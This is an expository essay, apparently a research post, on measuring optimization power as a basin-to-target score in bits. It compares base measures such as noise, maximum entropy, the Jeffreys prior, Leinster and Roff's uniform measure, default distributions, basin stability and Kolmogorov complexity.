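The other solution is to add small random disturbances to the system, so that it occasionally visits every part of the state space. This also leaves fewer invariant measures. Random disturbances in both directions move a population off 3/4 and off every exact cycle, so the corresponding point masses are no longer stationary. Qi, Shen and Yi study systems that preserve a measure with a positive, fairly regular density. They prove that if this measure is physical, then under a large class of small disturbances the noisy system has a unique stationary measure, which approaches the original one as the noise vanishes. Young credits Kolmogorov with the idea that such zero-noise limits are the measures one can truly observe.

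For a ball in syrup, the stationary density has a simple formula. Let the ball drift downhill at speed V′(x), where V is a function that describes the slope, and let D be the strength of the random kicks. If ρ is the density of the ball's position, the drift carries a current −V′ρ and the kicks carry a current −Dρ′ from crowded places to empty ones. With a wall at the rim, the two must cancel in the long run:

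V′ρ + Dρ′ = 0, so ρ is proportional to exp(−V/D).

The ball's speed is x, so V = x²/2. We can keep the noiseless ball's basin and target and measure both with ρ. (The noisy ball has no target in the strict sense, because a rare series of kicks can push it out of any region.) The score then depends on the strength of the noise and on whether the kicks are equally strong everywhere in distance or in height.

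| Noise strength D | Even in distance | Even in height |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.42 bits | 12.87 bits |
| 0.01 | 3.65 bits | 9.79 bits |
| 0.0001 | 0.55 bits | 6.47 bits |

With very strong noise, the slope hardly matters, and the scores approach the familiar 6.64 and 13.29 bits. With very weak noise, they approach zero. Noise can also make an infinite score finite. The square-root program, whose basin has infinite length, scores 5.07 bits for a tolerance of 0.01 with V = (x² − 2)² and D = 1.

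The score is high when the noise is so strong that the ball is rarely near the bottom, and it falls as the valley holds the ball more reliably. A measure of optimization should do the opposite. The score behaves this way because ρ is still produced by the complete system, including the slope, so it gives most weight to the places where the slope keeps the ball.

Physics can at least fix the strength of the noise. If the kicks come from heat, V/D is the ball's potential energy divided by the thermal energy, which is Boltzmann's constant times the temperature. At room temperature, lifting a one-gram ball to a rim one centimetre high takes about 2 × 10¹⁶ times the thermal energy. The part of the basin outside the target then has a weight below e^(−10¹²), and the score is effectively zero.

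Combining the two solutions gives a more sensible result. We level the ground, keep the wall at the rim and let heat move the ball. If the syrup has uniform temperature and thickness, the thermal kicks are equally strong at every distance, so the ball's long-run distribution is uniform over distance and the score is 6.64 bits. This is a physical reason to prefer distance to height, although it depends on imagining that the slope is level. Even on level ground, the distribution of a one-centimetre ball in thick syrup would take many times the age of the universe to become uniform over a metre.

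## Maximum entropy and symmetry

An older way to justify a uniform measure relies on ignorance instead of physics. If we know of no reason to expect one alternative more than another, we should give them equal probabilities. The economist John Maynard Keynes named this rule the *principle of indifference*. Applying it to starting states would give us a measure for any system.

For a die, the principle of indifference gives each face a probability of 1/6. A continuous range contains infinitely many alternatives, each with probability zero, so the principle has to apply to regions instead. Shackel (2007), in *Bertrand's Paradox and the Principle of Indifference*, explains that this requires a measure supplied in advance, and that regions of equal measure then get equal probabilities. The principle therefore only rescales the given measure to a total of one.

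### Bertrand's chords

In the 1880s, the mathematician Joseph Bertrand asked how likely a random chord of a circle is to be longer than the side of an equilateral triangle inscribed in it. A chord is longer than the side if its midpoint is less than half a radius from the centre. Suppose a machine takes any rod that lies across a hoop and slides it until it forms one of these long chords. The machine's optimization score depends on which probability measure we place on the chords.

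| Quantity spread evenly | Share of long chords | Machine's score |
|---|---|---|
| Direction of the chord from one of its ends | 1/3 | 1.58 bits |
| Distance of the midpoint from the centre | 1/2 | 1 bit |
| Position of the midpoint within the circle's area | 1/4 | 2 bits |

If one end of a chord is fixed, a third of the possible directions give a long chord. Half of the possible distances from the center are less than half the radius, but a circle with half the radius has only a quarter of the area.

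Shackel points out that a chord is a set of points in the plane, so area in the plane doesn't automatically measure sets of chords. Each answer to Bertrand's question depends on how chords are labelled with numbers, and a suitable labelling can give any probability from 0 to 1. Gyenis and Rédei (2015), in *Defusing Bertrand's paradox*, likewise interpret the paradox as a proof that indifference is not invariant under relabelling.

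Shackel would discard the answer 1/4 because all diameters share one midpoint, so the set of diameters has size zero even though together they cover the whole disc. This is a weak reason to prefer the other two answers, since the set of diameters also has size zero when we spread distances or directions evenly. Averaging the answers over all possible measures doesn't help either because, as Shackel notes, it requires a measure on the set of measures, where the paradox returns. His 2024 book, *Bertrand's Paradox and the Principle of Indifference*, ends by proposing to restrict the cases to which the principle applies.

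### Maximum entropy

Jaynes proposed a more general rule, the *maximum entropy principle*, under which one chooses the distribution with the highest entropy among those compatible with what one knows. Shannon's entropy, −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, is highest when all the alternatives are equally likely and zero when one of them is certain. In *Prior Probabilities* (1968), Jaynes presented the principle as a step towards removing the arbitrariness of prior probabilities, which people assign before they have data.

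An example from Leinster, in *The Uniform Measure*, shows what entropy adds to indifference. Tony goes swimming once a week, on a varying day. If we know only that he swims on weekends as often as on weekdays, symmetry gives each weekend day a probability of 1/4 and each weekday 1/10. If we also learn that Friday is as likely as Wednesday and Thursday together, symmetry no longer determines all the probabilities, but maximum entropy does, giving Monday and Tuesday 10.4% each, Wednesday and Thursday 7.3% each, and Friday 14.6%. A friend who makes sure Tony always swims on Friday would then score 2.77 bits of optimization.

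Altair's draft introduction to optimization uses the same principle to set the baseline probabilities for measuring optimization. Altair scores a state in essentially the same way as Yudkowsky. He treats all states as equally likely if we know nothing about the system, and otherwise recommends the maximum entropy distribution that fits what we know.

One of Altair's examples is a rocket that carries a sample from a distant planet back to Earth. We could spread the probability evenly over the whole region of space that contains both planets, over all outcomes that release the energy in the fuel, or over all orbits with that energy that pass through the launch site. Altair accepts that there is not always an objective choice and that the rocket's arrival becomes less surprising the more we assume we know.

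A note in the draft adds that the measure along the axis of states does not matter, because stretching the axis leaves the probabilities unchanged. This is correct once the probabilities are fixed, but someone who starts by assuming that all states on a continuous axis are equally likely still has to choose which variable the distribution is uniform in.

### The reference measure

The obvious counterpart of entropy for a continuous quantity is *differential entropy*, −∫ p(x) log₂ p(x) dx, where p is the probability density. Unlike ordinary entropy, it can be negative, and it changes with the coordinates. A new coordinate y stretches each small interval by the factor |dy/dx| and thins out the density by the same factor, so

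entropy in y = entropy in x + average of log₂ |dy/dx|.

In the example of the ball in the valley, height is the square of distance. A distribution that is uniform over distance has an entropy of 0 bits if we calculate with distances and −0.44 bits if we calculate with heights. A distribution that is uniform over height has −0.28 bits by distance and 0 bits by height. Two people who both maximize entropy will therefore choose different distributions if one uses distance and the other uses height, and the ball's score will be 6.64 bits for the first and 13.29 bits for the second.

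Jaynes corrected the formula by going back to finite lists. Divide the range into n small cells, and let m(x) be the density of cells, so that a short interval dx contains about n · m(x) dx of them. A cell at x then has a probability of about p(x)/(n · m(x)), and the ordinary entropy of the list of cells is about

log₂ n − ∫ p log₂(p/m) dx.

The first term grows without limit as the cells shrink, but it is the same for every p, so we can drop it. What remains is Jaynes's corrected entropy. A change of coordinates multiplies p and m by the same factor, so the corrected entropy does not change. But it depends on m, the density of the *reference measure*, which reflects how finely someone divided each part of the range.

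Suppose m has a total of one and we know only the range. The corrected entropy is the average of log₂(m/p) under p. Because the logarithm is concave, this average is at most the logarithm of the average of m/p, which is log₂ 1 = 0. It equals zero only when p = m. So without further information, maximizing entropy returns the reference measure m and cannot be used to find m.

The dependence remains even with further information. If we know the average of some quantity f(x), the distribution with the highest entropy has a density proportional to m(x)e^(−λf(x)), where the known average determines λ, so the reference measure is still a factor. For example, suppose we know that the square-root program's starting estimate is 1 on average. With length in x as the reference measure, the estimate follows the same exponential distribution as before, and the score is again 7.68 bits. With length in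 √x, the density is e^(−x/2)/√(2πx), and the score is 8.24 bits.

The same problem came up in an online discussion about whether an optimizer's target has to be small. One participant suggested using entropy instead of size, since a stronger optimizer leaves less to learn from seeing the end state. The reply was that differential entropy changes with the coordinates, while relative entropy, which has the same form as Jaynes's correction, depends on the underlying measure chosen.

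*Bertrand's paradox and the maximum entropy principle* (Shackel and Rowbottom, 2020) also shows that maximum entropy can't resolve the paradox. Some ways of labelling chords produce distributions with infinite entropy, so no single distribution has the highest entropy. If all of these distributions agreed on the probability of a long chord, it would have to be 1/2, because exchanging the labels of long and short chords turns one such distribution into another. By the same argument, chords shorter than half the triangle's side and chords between half the side and the full side would each have a probability of 1/2. These three probabilities add up to more than one, so the distributions must disagree. A reference measure with a finite total would block this argument by capping the corrected entropy, but the choice of that measure would then determine the answer.

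### Jaynes's symmetry argument

Jaynes hoped that symmetry could determine the missing measure. In *The Well-Posed Problem* (1973), he argued that Bertrand's question has a unique answer after all. The question does not specify the circle's orientation, size or location, so if it has a definite answer, that answer can't depend on them.

1. Orientation: the density of midpoints depends only on their distance r from the centre.
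2. Size: let F(u) be the probability that the midpoint lies within a fraction u of the radius. A line that crosses a smaller circle with the same centre has the same midpoint in both circles. If F is the same for both, then F(uv) = F(u)F(v), which requires F(u) = u^q for some positive q.
3. Location: the same line may cross a second circle whose centre is a distance b away. Its midpoint there is at distance |r − b cos θ| from the new centre, where θ is the angle between the direction of the first midpoint and that of the shift. The probability per unit of r and θ is proportional to r^(q−1), so the two circles can follow the same law only if r^(q−1) = |r − b cos θ|^(q−1) for all such lines. This requires q = 1.

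A chord is long with probability F(1/2) = 2^(−q), so the machine that slides rods scores q bits. The first two symmetries allow any positive score, and the third fixes it at 1 bit.

Jaynes and a colleague, Charles Tyler, tested the result by tossing broom straws onto a five-inch circle on the floor. The chord lengths from 128 successful tosses fitted the prediction closely. Jaynes attributed this to the throwers' lack of skill. He argued that any other distribution of straws would produce different chord lengths on slightly displaced circles, which would require more control than people who can barely hit the circle have.

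*Failure and Uses of Jaynes' Principle of Transformation Groups* (Drory, 2015) derives all three of Bertrand's answers from the same symmetries. Suppose one throws a dart at the circle and turns a straw around the dart until the dart marks the midpoint of the chord. Moving the circle then changes the chord but not the midpoint, so the density of midpoints must be the same everywhere, which gives 1/4. To get 1/3, one can balance a stick on the edge of the circle and let it fall. In Drory's 700 trials, the stick fell across the circle 363 times and formed a long chord in 123 of those, or 33.9%.

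Drory concludes that a symmetry leads to a definite equation only after someone has chosen a procedure for selecting chords. Shackel similarly objects that Jaynes solved the problem for straws tossed across a plane, whereas Bertrand asked about chords in general.

This objection is less serious for a physical machine, because its rods arrive in some particular way. Norton makes a similar point in *Problems for Probability* about dice, whose probabilities are unambiguous because we make them as perfect cubes and roll them vigorously. But these probabilities come from how people make and throw dice, not from ignorance. The machine scores 1 bit if the person supplying its rods tosses them and 2 bits if that person uses darts.

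Jaynes admitted he could not apply the method to every problem. One example is a mixture of water and wine that is known to be at least half wine. A uniform distribution over the proportion of wine gives a probability of 1/2 that the mixture is at least three-quarters wine, while a uniform distribution over the ratio of water to wine gives 1/3. Jaynes suspected that this problem leaves so much unspecified that no distribution can have all the required symmetries.

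### Quantities without a preferred unit

Symmetry singles out a measure for a positive quantity x that has no preferred unit. If the density m keeps its form when we change units from x to cx, then c · m(cx) = m(x) for every c, so m(x) is proportional to 1/x. Every interval from one value to its double then has the same size. Taking powers changes the measure only by a constant factor, because dy/y = k dx/x when y = x^k. Distance and height therefore give the same measure for the ball, up to that factor.

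Unfortunately, both the ball's basin and its target have infinite size under this measure, because the distance can halve infinitely often on the way to zero. If we ignore distances below a cut-off ε, the score is

log₂( ln(1/ε) / ln(0.01/ε) ).

This is 1 bit for ε = 10⁻⁴ and 0.58 bits for ε = 10⁻⁶, and it approaches zero as the cut-off shrinks.

The ball's motion multiplies every distance by the same factor, as a change of units does. The 1/x measure is therefore invariant under this motion, and an invariant measure cannot give a positive score when the sizes are finite.

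The same difficulty arises for every system whose motion shares the symmetry that determines the measure. Suppose that a group of transformations leaves exactly one probability measure unchanged, as the rotations of a circle do. Suppose also that transforming a state and then letting it move gives the same result as letting it move and then transforming it. Moving the measure forward one step then gives a probability measure that the group also leaves unchanged. Since only one measure has this property, the motion must preserve it, and any target of positive size therefore has a score of zero.

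The optimizing process must therefore break a symmetry for that symmetry to be useful. For example, a compass needle's pivot is the same in every direction, which makes angle a sensible measure. A needle that settles within one degree of north then scores log₂ 180, or 7.49 bits. The earth's magnetic field breaks this symmetry by turning the needle north. Measuring by angle therefore bases the measure on the needle without the field, much as the pest controller's score was based on the insects without the controller.

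### The Jeffreys prior

In 1946, the geophysicist Harold Jeffreys proposed a measure that does not require a symmetry. It requires an *observation model*, which gives the probability of each possible set of data for each value of an unknown quantity θ. The *Fisher information* is

I(θ) = average of ( ∂ ln p(data | θ) / ∂θ )²,

where the average is over the data that θ would produce. It is large where a small change in θ has a large effect on the data. The *Jeffreys prior* has a density proportional to √I(θ). If we replace θ by another coordinate φ, the derivative gains a factor of dθ/dφ, so

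√I(φ) dφ = √I(θ) dθ.

The sizes of regions therefore do not change, and the Jeffreys prior passes the coordinate test.

Let θ be the probability that a bent coin lands heads. The derivative is 1/θ for heads and −1/(1 − θ) for tails, so one toss gives

I(θ) = θ · 1/θ² + (1 − θ) · 1/(1 − θ)² = 1/(θ(1 − θ)).

The Jeffreys prior is then 1/(π√(θ(1 − θ))), which is also the long-run density of the logistic map. It gives more weight to values near 0 and 1, where a given small difference in θ is easier to detect. Tossing the coin n times multiplies I by n everywhere, so the score stays the same.

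A different rule for when to stop tossing can change the score. If someone tosses the coin until it first lands heads, the average number of tosses is 1/θ, so I(θ) is 1/(θ²(1 − θ)) and the density is proportional to 1/(θ√(1 − θ)). Jaeger, in *A Representation Theorem and Applications to Measure Selection and Noninformative Priors*, uses an invariance argument to justify another candidate, *Haldane's prior*, which is proportional to 1/(θ(1 − θ)) for a coin.

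Suppose two machines accept coins with any θ from 0.1 to 0.9. One bends each coin until θ is between 0.49 and 0.51, and the other until θ is between 0.10 and 0.11.

| Measure | Target 0.49 to 0.51 | Target 0.10 to 0.11 |
|---|---|---|
| Length in θ | 5.32 bits | 6.32 bits |
| Jeffreys prior, fixed number of tosses | 5.53 bits | 5.83 bits |
| Jeffreys prior, tossing until the first heads | 5.72 bits | 4.89 bits |
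| Haldane's prior | 5.78 bits | 5.37 bits |

The second machine is the stronger optimizer in the first two rows and the weaker one in the last two. The middle rows differ only in when an observer stops tossing, which doesn't affect either machine.

### Chentsov's theorem

The mathematician Nikolai Chentsov proved that the Fisher information is special in that it doesn't change when an outcome is split in a way that adds no information about the parameter. Suppose that after every tails, someone rolls a die and records whether it shows a six. This splits tails into two outcomes but provides no information about the coin, so it should not affect how far apart two values of θ are. I(θ) stays the same because the derivative of the log-probability is still −1/(1 − θ) for both new outcomes, and their probabilities add up to 1 − θ.

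Chentsov considered all smooth ways to measure distances between neighbouring probability distributions on finite sets of outcomes (Riemannian metrics). He showed that, up to a constant factor, the Fisher information metric is the only one that is unaffected by every split of this kind. The Jeffreys prior is the volume measure defined by this metric.

Chentsov's theorem is about distances, and a measure does not have to come from a distance, so the theorem does not rule out Haldane's prior. It also applies to probability distributions of data, whereas basins and targets consist of physical states. An observation model has to connect the two, and the model depends on the instrument. If a camera records the ball's distance from the bottom with the same error everywhere, I is constant in x and the score is 6.64 bits. An altimeter with the same error at every height gives 13.29 bits. An instrument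 whose error is a fixed percentage of the distance gives the 1/x measure, for which the score is undefined.

The ball in the syrup has no sensors, but some systems do contain an observation model. A robot vacuum cleaner has sensors whose errors at each place on the floor are a physical fact. If those errors set the measure, however, a new sensor that is especially accurate near the charging area would increase the target's share of the floor and lower the robot's score, even if the sensor helped the robot to park.

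### A measure from distances

Leinster and Emily Roff start from a *metric*, a rule that gives the distance d between any two points. They convert distance into similarity, e^(−d), which is 1 for identical points and close to 0 for distant ones. A point's typicality is its average similarity to a point drawn at random from a given probability measure. The lower the average typicality, the more spread out the measure. This average can be taken in many ways, and Leinster and Roff proved that some measure is the most spread out no matter which is used.

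This measure is not always uniform. On a line of length L, it puts a weight of 1/(L + 2) on each end and spreads the rest evenly, which makes every point equally typical. The target includes the bottom of the valley, which is one end of the slope, so it gets extra weight. If the target is always a hundredth of the slope, the ball scores 1.57 bits on a slope 1 unit long, 5.67 bits on one 100 units long and 6.63 bits on one 10,000 units long. Leinster and Roff remove this dependence on units by magnifying all distances without limit. The measure then approaches what they call the *uniform measure*, under which the ball scores 6.64 bits.

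The uniform measure agrees with the obvious choice in several cases. On a finite space, it gives every point equal weight. On a closed, bounded region of ordinary space with positive volume, it is the usual volume. On a circle, it is the measure that rotations leave unchanged.

A disadvantage of magnifying the distances is that it makes the measure more sensitive to splitting a state into two nearly identical ones. If two points are close together and a third is far away, the most spread-out measure gives them weights of about 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2, so splitting a state hardly affects the others. In the limit of infinite magnification, each point gets 1/3, so splitting a state does change the weights of the others. With a finite scale, the software update that split the squares on the vacuum cleaner's map would have changed the score much less, but someone would have had to choose the scale.

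Physical space provides a metric for positions, although one could also measure the distance between two places on the slope by their difference in height. Other states have no obvious metric. One could compare two states of a battery by their charge or their voltage, and two stored numbers by their difference or their ratio.

For mechanical systems, distance can be defined by the kinetic energy needed to make a small change of configuration in a given time. The resulting volume agrees with Liouville volume if we allow the same range of kinetic energies in every configuration. For the ball, this volume is length along the slope. A second metric uses the heat produced by the syrup's drag during the same small change. The two metrics give the same score if the syrup is equally thick everywhere. If it is four times as thick within 0.01 of the bottom, distances there double under the second metric,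 because the heat grows with the square of the distance covered. The score is then log₂(1.01/0.02), or 5.66 bits, while the kinetic-energy metric still gives 6.64. Both metrics come from the system itself, so someone still has to choose between them.

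## What would have happened without the optimizer

Two of the more sensible measures so far describe a system without its optimizing part, as with the insects without their pest controller and the compass needle without the earth's magnetic field. A *default distribution* is defined this way. It gives the probabilities of outcomes if the optimizer were absent or inactive, so a target is small if the system would rarely have ended up there anyway.

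Yudkowsky already interprets his measure this way in *Measuring Optimization Power*. MacDermott and Oldenziel make the idea explicit in *Towards Measures of Optimisation*. They assume a default distribution p, which can describe what one expects to happen if one does nothing or takes some standard action. With p as the measure, Yudkowsky's score for an outcome x becomes

score of x = −log₂ p(outcomes at least as good as x).

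If an action can have several outcomes, its score is their average score, weighted by how likely the action makes each one.

### A robot that tidies a room

In MacDermott's example, a robot tidies a room that can only be tidy or untidy. The robot's builder puts the probability that the room would become tidy without the robot at 1/2048. If the robot tidies the room, it scores log₂ 2048, or 11 bits. Weighting the two outcomes equally would give it 1 bit. An untidy room scores zero, so a robot that fails half the time averages 5.5 bits.

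The score no longer depends on how the room is described. If someone splits "untidy" into a thousand kinds of mess, counting gives log₂ 1001, or 9.97 bits, but the thousand kinds still have a total probability of 2047/2048, so the robot still scores 11 bits. Changing continuous coordinates doesn't affect the score either, because a tidy room has the same probability whether one records the area of floor covered in toys or the square root of that area.

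Any measure survives these changes if one carries it over correctly. A default distribution also determines how to weight new details, which the inheritance rule for merged cells left open. Suppose the owner also wants the books in alphabetical order. The default distribution gives the fraction of tidy rooms that would have had their books in order without the robot. If that fraction is one in eight, a robot that tidies the room and orders the books scores 14 bits.

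Using a default distribution also keeps outcomes that never happen from affecting the score. One commenter imagined a list of outcomes that includes the laws of physics continuing to hold and a huge number of ways to break them. With a million such ways, counting outcomes would give about 20 bits to any process that prefers the laws unbroken, even if it did nothing. Under a sensible default distribution, the laws hold with a probability of practically one, so the process scores zero.

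The default distribution describes how things would end without the optimizer, but a basin is a set of starting states, and starting and ending states can be distributed very differently. Suppose half of all mornings start with a tidy room, but children play there during the day, so that only one evening in 2048 would be tidy without the robot. If the robot succeeds from every starting state, the basin-to-target score is 1 bit when we weight states by their frequency in the morning, and 11 bits when we weight them by their frequency in the evening without the robot. The evening figure is higher because it also counts the robot's success in keeping the room tidy despite the children. MacDermott and Oldenziel allow the default to describe the situation before anyone acts, so their definition permits both figures.

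### Rare results and good results

A participant in the forum discussion *How to measure optimisation power* said that an AI system is nothing to fear if its solution is ten thousand bits harder to find than a human's but only slightly better. The score above measures how rare a result is but not how much better it is.

The researcher Scott Garrabrant has suggested a score based on expected utility, the average of numbers rating how good each outcome is. The score is the smallest divergence from the default among all distributions whose expected utility is at least as high as what the optimizer achieved. An optimizer therefore gets no credit for unnecessary changes, such as repainting a room it only had to tidy.

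For example, suppose a lottery ticket pays 100 euros or nothing with equal probability, and someone exchanges it for a certain 51 euros. The default chance of getting at least 51 euros was one half, so the exchange scores 1 bit by the earlier formula, as much as a certain 100 euros would. If euros measure utility, raising the chance of winning from 50% to 51% would have been just as good. With q for the changed probabilities, the divergence is

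Σ q log₂(q/p) ≈ 0.0003 bits.

Swapping p and q, as Garrabrant's published formula does, hardly affects this example. But if the tidying robot never fails, the swap would give it an infinite score instead of 11 bits. Both versions require someone to supply a default distribution.

### Beliefs about the room or facts about the room

The default distribution in MacDermott's example is the builder's beliefs. In the comments under *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, Garrett Baker objected to measuring optimization with prior probabilities at all. The more someone understands an optimizer, the better they can predict its results, so learning about it would seem to make it less of an optimizer on such a measure. For example, if a programmer knew where their optimization algorithm would end up, it would not count as an optimization algorithm under this measure.

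A defender of the score replied that the probabilities are those that would hold without the optimizer. People who know about the optimizer aren't surprised when it succeeds, but they can still work out how surprising the same result would have been without it. Baker answered that nothing would then be an optimizer to someone who knew everything. He compared the score to a definition of "atom" that depends on how well the atom hypothesis predicts what we see. The defender said that the score measures optimization but doesn't define it, much as length measures objects but doesn't define what an object is.

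Another commenter found this comparison unconvincing, because length is a property of the object, while a probability is part of someone's picture of the world. The commenter saw the same puzzle in thermodynamics. If entropy is uncertainty, as Jaynes held, then it sounds as though ice cubes melt because we become less sure of their state. (Altair's answer replaces uncertainty with Kolmogorov complexity.)

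MacDermott used the robot to show that Baker's problem does not arise. All 11 bits come from the builder's beliefs about the room without the robot, not from doubt about the robot, and more knowledge can raise the score. If the builder learns that a room becomes tidy without the robot only once in a million times, the robot's score rises to about 20 bits.

A critic replied that the room without the robot exists only in the mind, because with complete information there would be only one way for the world to go and no alternative to compare it with. MacDermott thought that this objection would count against every definition that mentions what would have happened otherwise. He added that anyone who distrusts counterfactuals can run a controlled experiment by setting up a messy room, recording what happens with the robot, then setting the room up again in the same way and recording what happens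 without it.

I think MacDermott has the better argument about knowledge of the robot, but complete knowledge of the *room* is a bigger problem than this exchange suggests. If the laws of motion are deterministic and the builder knows the room's exact state, the default distribution puts all its probability on a single outcome. The robot then scores zero if it does no better than that outcome and infinity if it does better. MacDermott says one has to avoid probabilities of zero, but a perfectly informed builder could not avoid them. A finite positive score requires either some ignorance about the room or a collection of rooms that turn out differently.

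### What a controlled experiment can measure

A collection of rooms makes the default distribution a matter of fact, because one can count how many become tidy without the robot. A single pair of trials is not enough. If 2,048 rooms without a robot all stay untidy, a default chance of becoming tidy above about 0.15% is implausible at the usual 95% confidence level, so the robot would score at least 9.4 bits. Showing in this way that a robot scores at least 20 bits would take about three million rooms. Nobody can count how often 10²⁹ atoms form a car by chance, so a high score usually has to rely on a theory of what would have happened without the optimizer.

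Setting up every room the same way would bring back the problem of scores that are either zero or infinite, so the rooms have to differ, and someone has to decide how. Suppose the 1/2048 comes from the homes of people who live alone and never tidy up, while in family homes a parent tidies the room every eighth evening. The same robot scores 11 bits in the first kind of home and 3 bits in the second. In an equal mixture, the default chance is about 6.3%, and the robot scores 3.99 bits.

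The experimenter also has to choose what takes the robot's place. If the robot is secretly switched off, the room stays untidy because the owner trusts the robot to do the work, and the robot scores 11 bits. If the owner knows there is no robot and tidies the room by hand nine times out of ten, the robot scores only 0.15 bits. Both experiments are sound, but the first measures what the robot does while people rely on it, and the second measures what it adds to a household that could manage without it.

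The commenter who raised the puzzle about ice cubes called this choice "the entire problem". It is easy to get a taco in Berkeley and hard to get one in a desert. A default distribution can reflect this by making tacos less probable in the desert, but whoever chooses the distribution must then already know what makes a task hard, which is close to what the measure was supposed to determine. The commenter still expected there to be a correct default distribution, depending partly on the world and partly on our picture of it.

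I think the charge of circularity is too strong. We can find out how often tacos turn up in deserts, or how often rooms get tidied, without any theory of optimization. The commenter's other example is harder to answer. One button brings about the best possible world, and the button beside it produces a taco. Both are equally easy to press, yet counting outcomes gives the first press vastly more bits. Measured against a default, the scores depend on which default we choose, and nothing about the buttons determines that choice. If the default is a random press of one of the two buttons, the best world scores 1 bit and the taco scores zero. If the default is that nobody is near the buttons, the best world again gets an enormous score.

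### Finding the optimizer in order to remove it

Abram Demski, another researcher on the theory of agents, objects that one has to locate an agent before one can imagine the world without it. He is responding to Yudkowsky's example of a friend driving Yudkowsky to the airport in an unfamiliar city. Yudkowsky can't predict the friend's turns but can predict that they will arrive. To score the friend, one might imagine a driver who turns at random. If there are ten intersections with three directions each, and only one route gets there in time, the random driver succeeds on average once in 3¹⁰ = 59,049 trips, and the friend scores 15.85 bits.

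Demski finds this baseline rather artificial, because it doesn't follow from what Yudkowsky believes. Yudkowsky believes that his friend is a capable driver, so he expects them to reach the airport whichever way the friend turns first, and the score is close to zero. To get the random driver, one has to forget the friend's skill but keep everything else one knows about cars and streets. Demski grants that it is often clear how to do this, but he suspects that a general procedure would need a way to detect agents in order to determine what to forget. The score could then be used to check agents that one had already found, but not to find them.

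Even after the friend has been identified as the optimizer, there are several ways to remove him from the scenario. If the car has no driver, it stays parked and never reaches the airport, which gives the friend an infinite score. If he is replaced by a driver who turns at random at intersections, that driver still stops at red lights and keeps to the road, so the 15.85 bits measure only the friend's choice of route.

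This objection matters little for the tidying robot, which can easily be removed. It matters more for Flint's tree in its sealed cube of soil and air, because the cube doesn't divide into an optimizer and the material it acts on. The seedling is the obvious candidate for the optimizer, but its score depends on what else is in the soil. If we remove it and other seeds in the soil would produce a similar tree half the time, the seedling scores 1 bit. In sterile soil, a tree could appear only if the atoms happened to assemble into one, so the same seedling would have an astronomically high score even if it grew in exactly the same way.

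We could also remove the soil fungi that help to feed the tree. If the seedling would still grow up one time in four without them, the fungi score 2 bits, one bit more than the seedling scored in soil with other seeds. Flint would treat the whole cube as the optimizing system, but if we removed the cube, there would be nothing left that could have a default outcome.

### Weighting states by the disturbances that cause them

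One can also leave the system intact and ask which states its surroundings push it into. Peter Menck and colleagues introduced a quantity of this kind in 2013 under the name *basin stability*: the probability that a system returns to its usual state after a random disturbance, which may be large. If ρ is the probability density of the states in which disturbances leave the system, then

basin stability = ∫_B ρ(x) dx,

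the share of disturbances that leave the system inside its basin B.

To estimate basin stability, one draws a disturbance at random, simulates what happens next and repeats this many times. The estimate is the share of runs in which the system returns. For N runs and a true value S, the typical error is √(S(1 − S)/N), which is 0.018 for 500 runs and a true value of 0.8. The formula doesn't include the number of dimensions, because basin stability is only a share. The absolute volume of a packing's basin, by contrast, is very hard to measure when there are many dimensions. A very small share still takes many runs to estimate accurately.

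The ball in the syrup shows how this relates to the basin-to-target score. Suppose the ball rests at the bottom, the ground beyond the rim slopes away without end, and occasional pushes move the ball up the slope by exponentially distributed distances. The distribution of these pushes can then determine the weights of both the basin and the target, which is still the interval from 0 to 0.01.

| Average push | Basin stability | Basin-to-target score |
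|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.66 bits |
| 0.2 | 0.99 | 4.35 bits |
| 1 | 0.63 | 5.99 bits |
| 10 | 0.10 | 6.57 bits |

As the pushes get stronger, the ball returns less often, but its score rises. The score depends only on the pushes from which the ball returns, and it is higher when fewer of these leave the ball within the target before it rolls back. Most gentle pushes leave the ball within the target, so the score is low. Very strong pushes spread the ball almost evenly over the part of the slope inside the valley, so the score approaches the 6.64 bits obtained by using length as the measure.

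Under constant noise, the ball's score was lower the more firmly the valley held it, because the measure was based on where the ball spent its time. Here ρ is based only on where the pushes put the ball. If the pushes are far enough apart in time for the ball to settle between them, a steeper valley of the same width gives the same score.

This proposal is attractive because ρ can come from observation. An engineer can log the gusts that hit a bridge or the faults that hit a power grid, and two engineers with the same log should get the same score, whether they record distances or heights. An engineer without a log might assume that every state up to the rim is equally likely, but would then have to choose again between equal likelihood in distance and in height. Even a good log contains little information about rare events, since ten years of records may not include the storm that would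 carry the ball over the rim.

The score now depends on the system's surroundings as well as the system itself. The same valley scores 0.66 bits in a sheltered place and 5.99 bits in a windy one. For some purposes this dependence is useful, since a thermostat has nothing to do in a room where the temperature never changes. But two people who know everything about how the ball moves can still disagree about the score if they don't know how windy it is, so the no-choice test fails unless the wind counts as part of the system.

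This approach suits a tree in a forest better than a default distribution does, because foresters can record storms and droughts without deciding which part of the tree does the optimizing. Flint's cube, however, is sealed, so any disturbance has to come from outside, and its probability depends on who opens the cube and why.

We also learn little from disturbances about how a system first reaches its target. A storm can break an oak's branches but can't turn the oak back into an acorn. If someone removes a wall at night, Flint's builders need a day to replace it, but a measure based on such disturbances gives almost no weight to the pile of timber the builders started with.

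## Weighting states by description length

A measure based on description length gives more weight to states with shorter descriptions and uses the theory of computation to define "short". Unlike default distributions, it does not depend on facts outside the optimizing system, such as how a household manages without its robot.

### Kolmogorov complexity and the universal prior

Suppose we write each state as a string of zeros and ones. The *Kolmogorov complexity* of a string x, written K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs x on a fixed *universal machine*, a computer that can imitate any other computer when given a suitable interpreter. A string of a million zeros has low complexity because a short program can print it in a loop. Most strings have no program much shorter than themselves. Fewer than 2^(n−10) programs are shorter than n − 10 bits, so fewer than one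 in a thousand strings of length n have a complexity below n − 10.

The machine has to recognize where a program ends, so no program may be the beginning of another. If we feed such a machine random bits, it reads any particular program of length k with probability 2^(−k), and it can read only one program. The probabilities therefore add up to at most one, which gives Kraft's inequality:

sum of 2^(−K(x)) over all strings x ≤ 1.

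We can give each string x the weight m(x) = 2^(−K(x)), where K(x) is the length of the shortest program that outputs x. This weighting is the *universal prior*, and the size of a region is the total weight of its strings. The prior is called universal because, if a short program can compute some other probability distribution, the prior gives every string at least a fixed fraction of its weight under that distribution. *Foundations of algorithmic thermodynamics* (Ebtekar and Hutter, 2023) uses this property to compare kinds of entropy.

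### Changing the machine

The definition leaves the choice of machine open. Let U and V be two universal machines. If an interpreter of length a lets U run V's programs, we can put it in front of V's shortest program for x and get a program for x on U. The same works in the other direction with an interpreter of length b, so

K_U(x) ≤ K_V(x) + a and K_V(x) ≤ K_U(x) + b.

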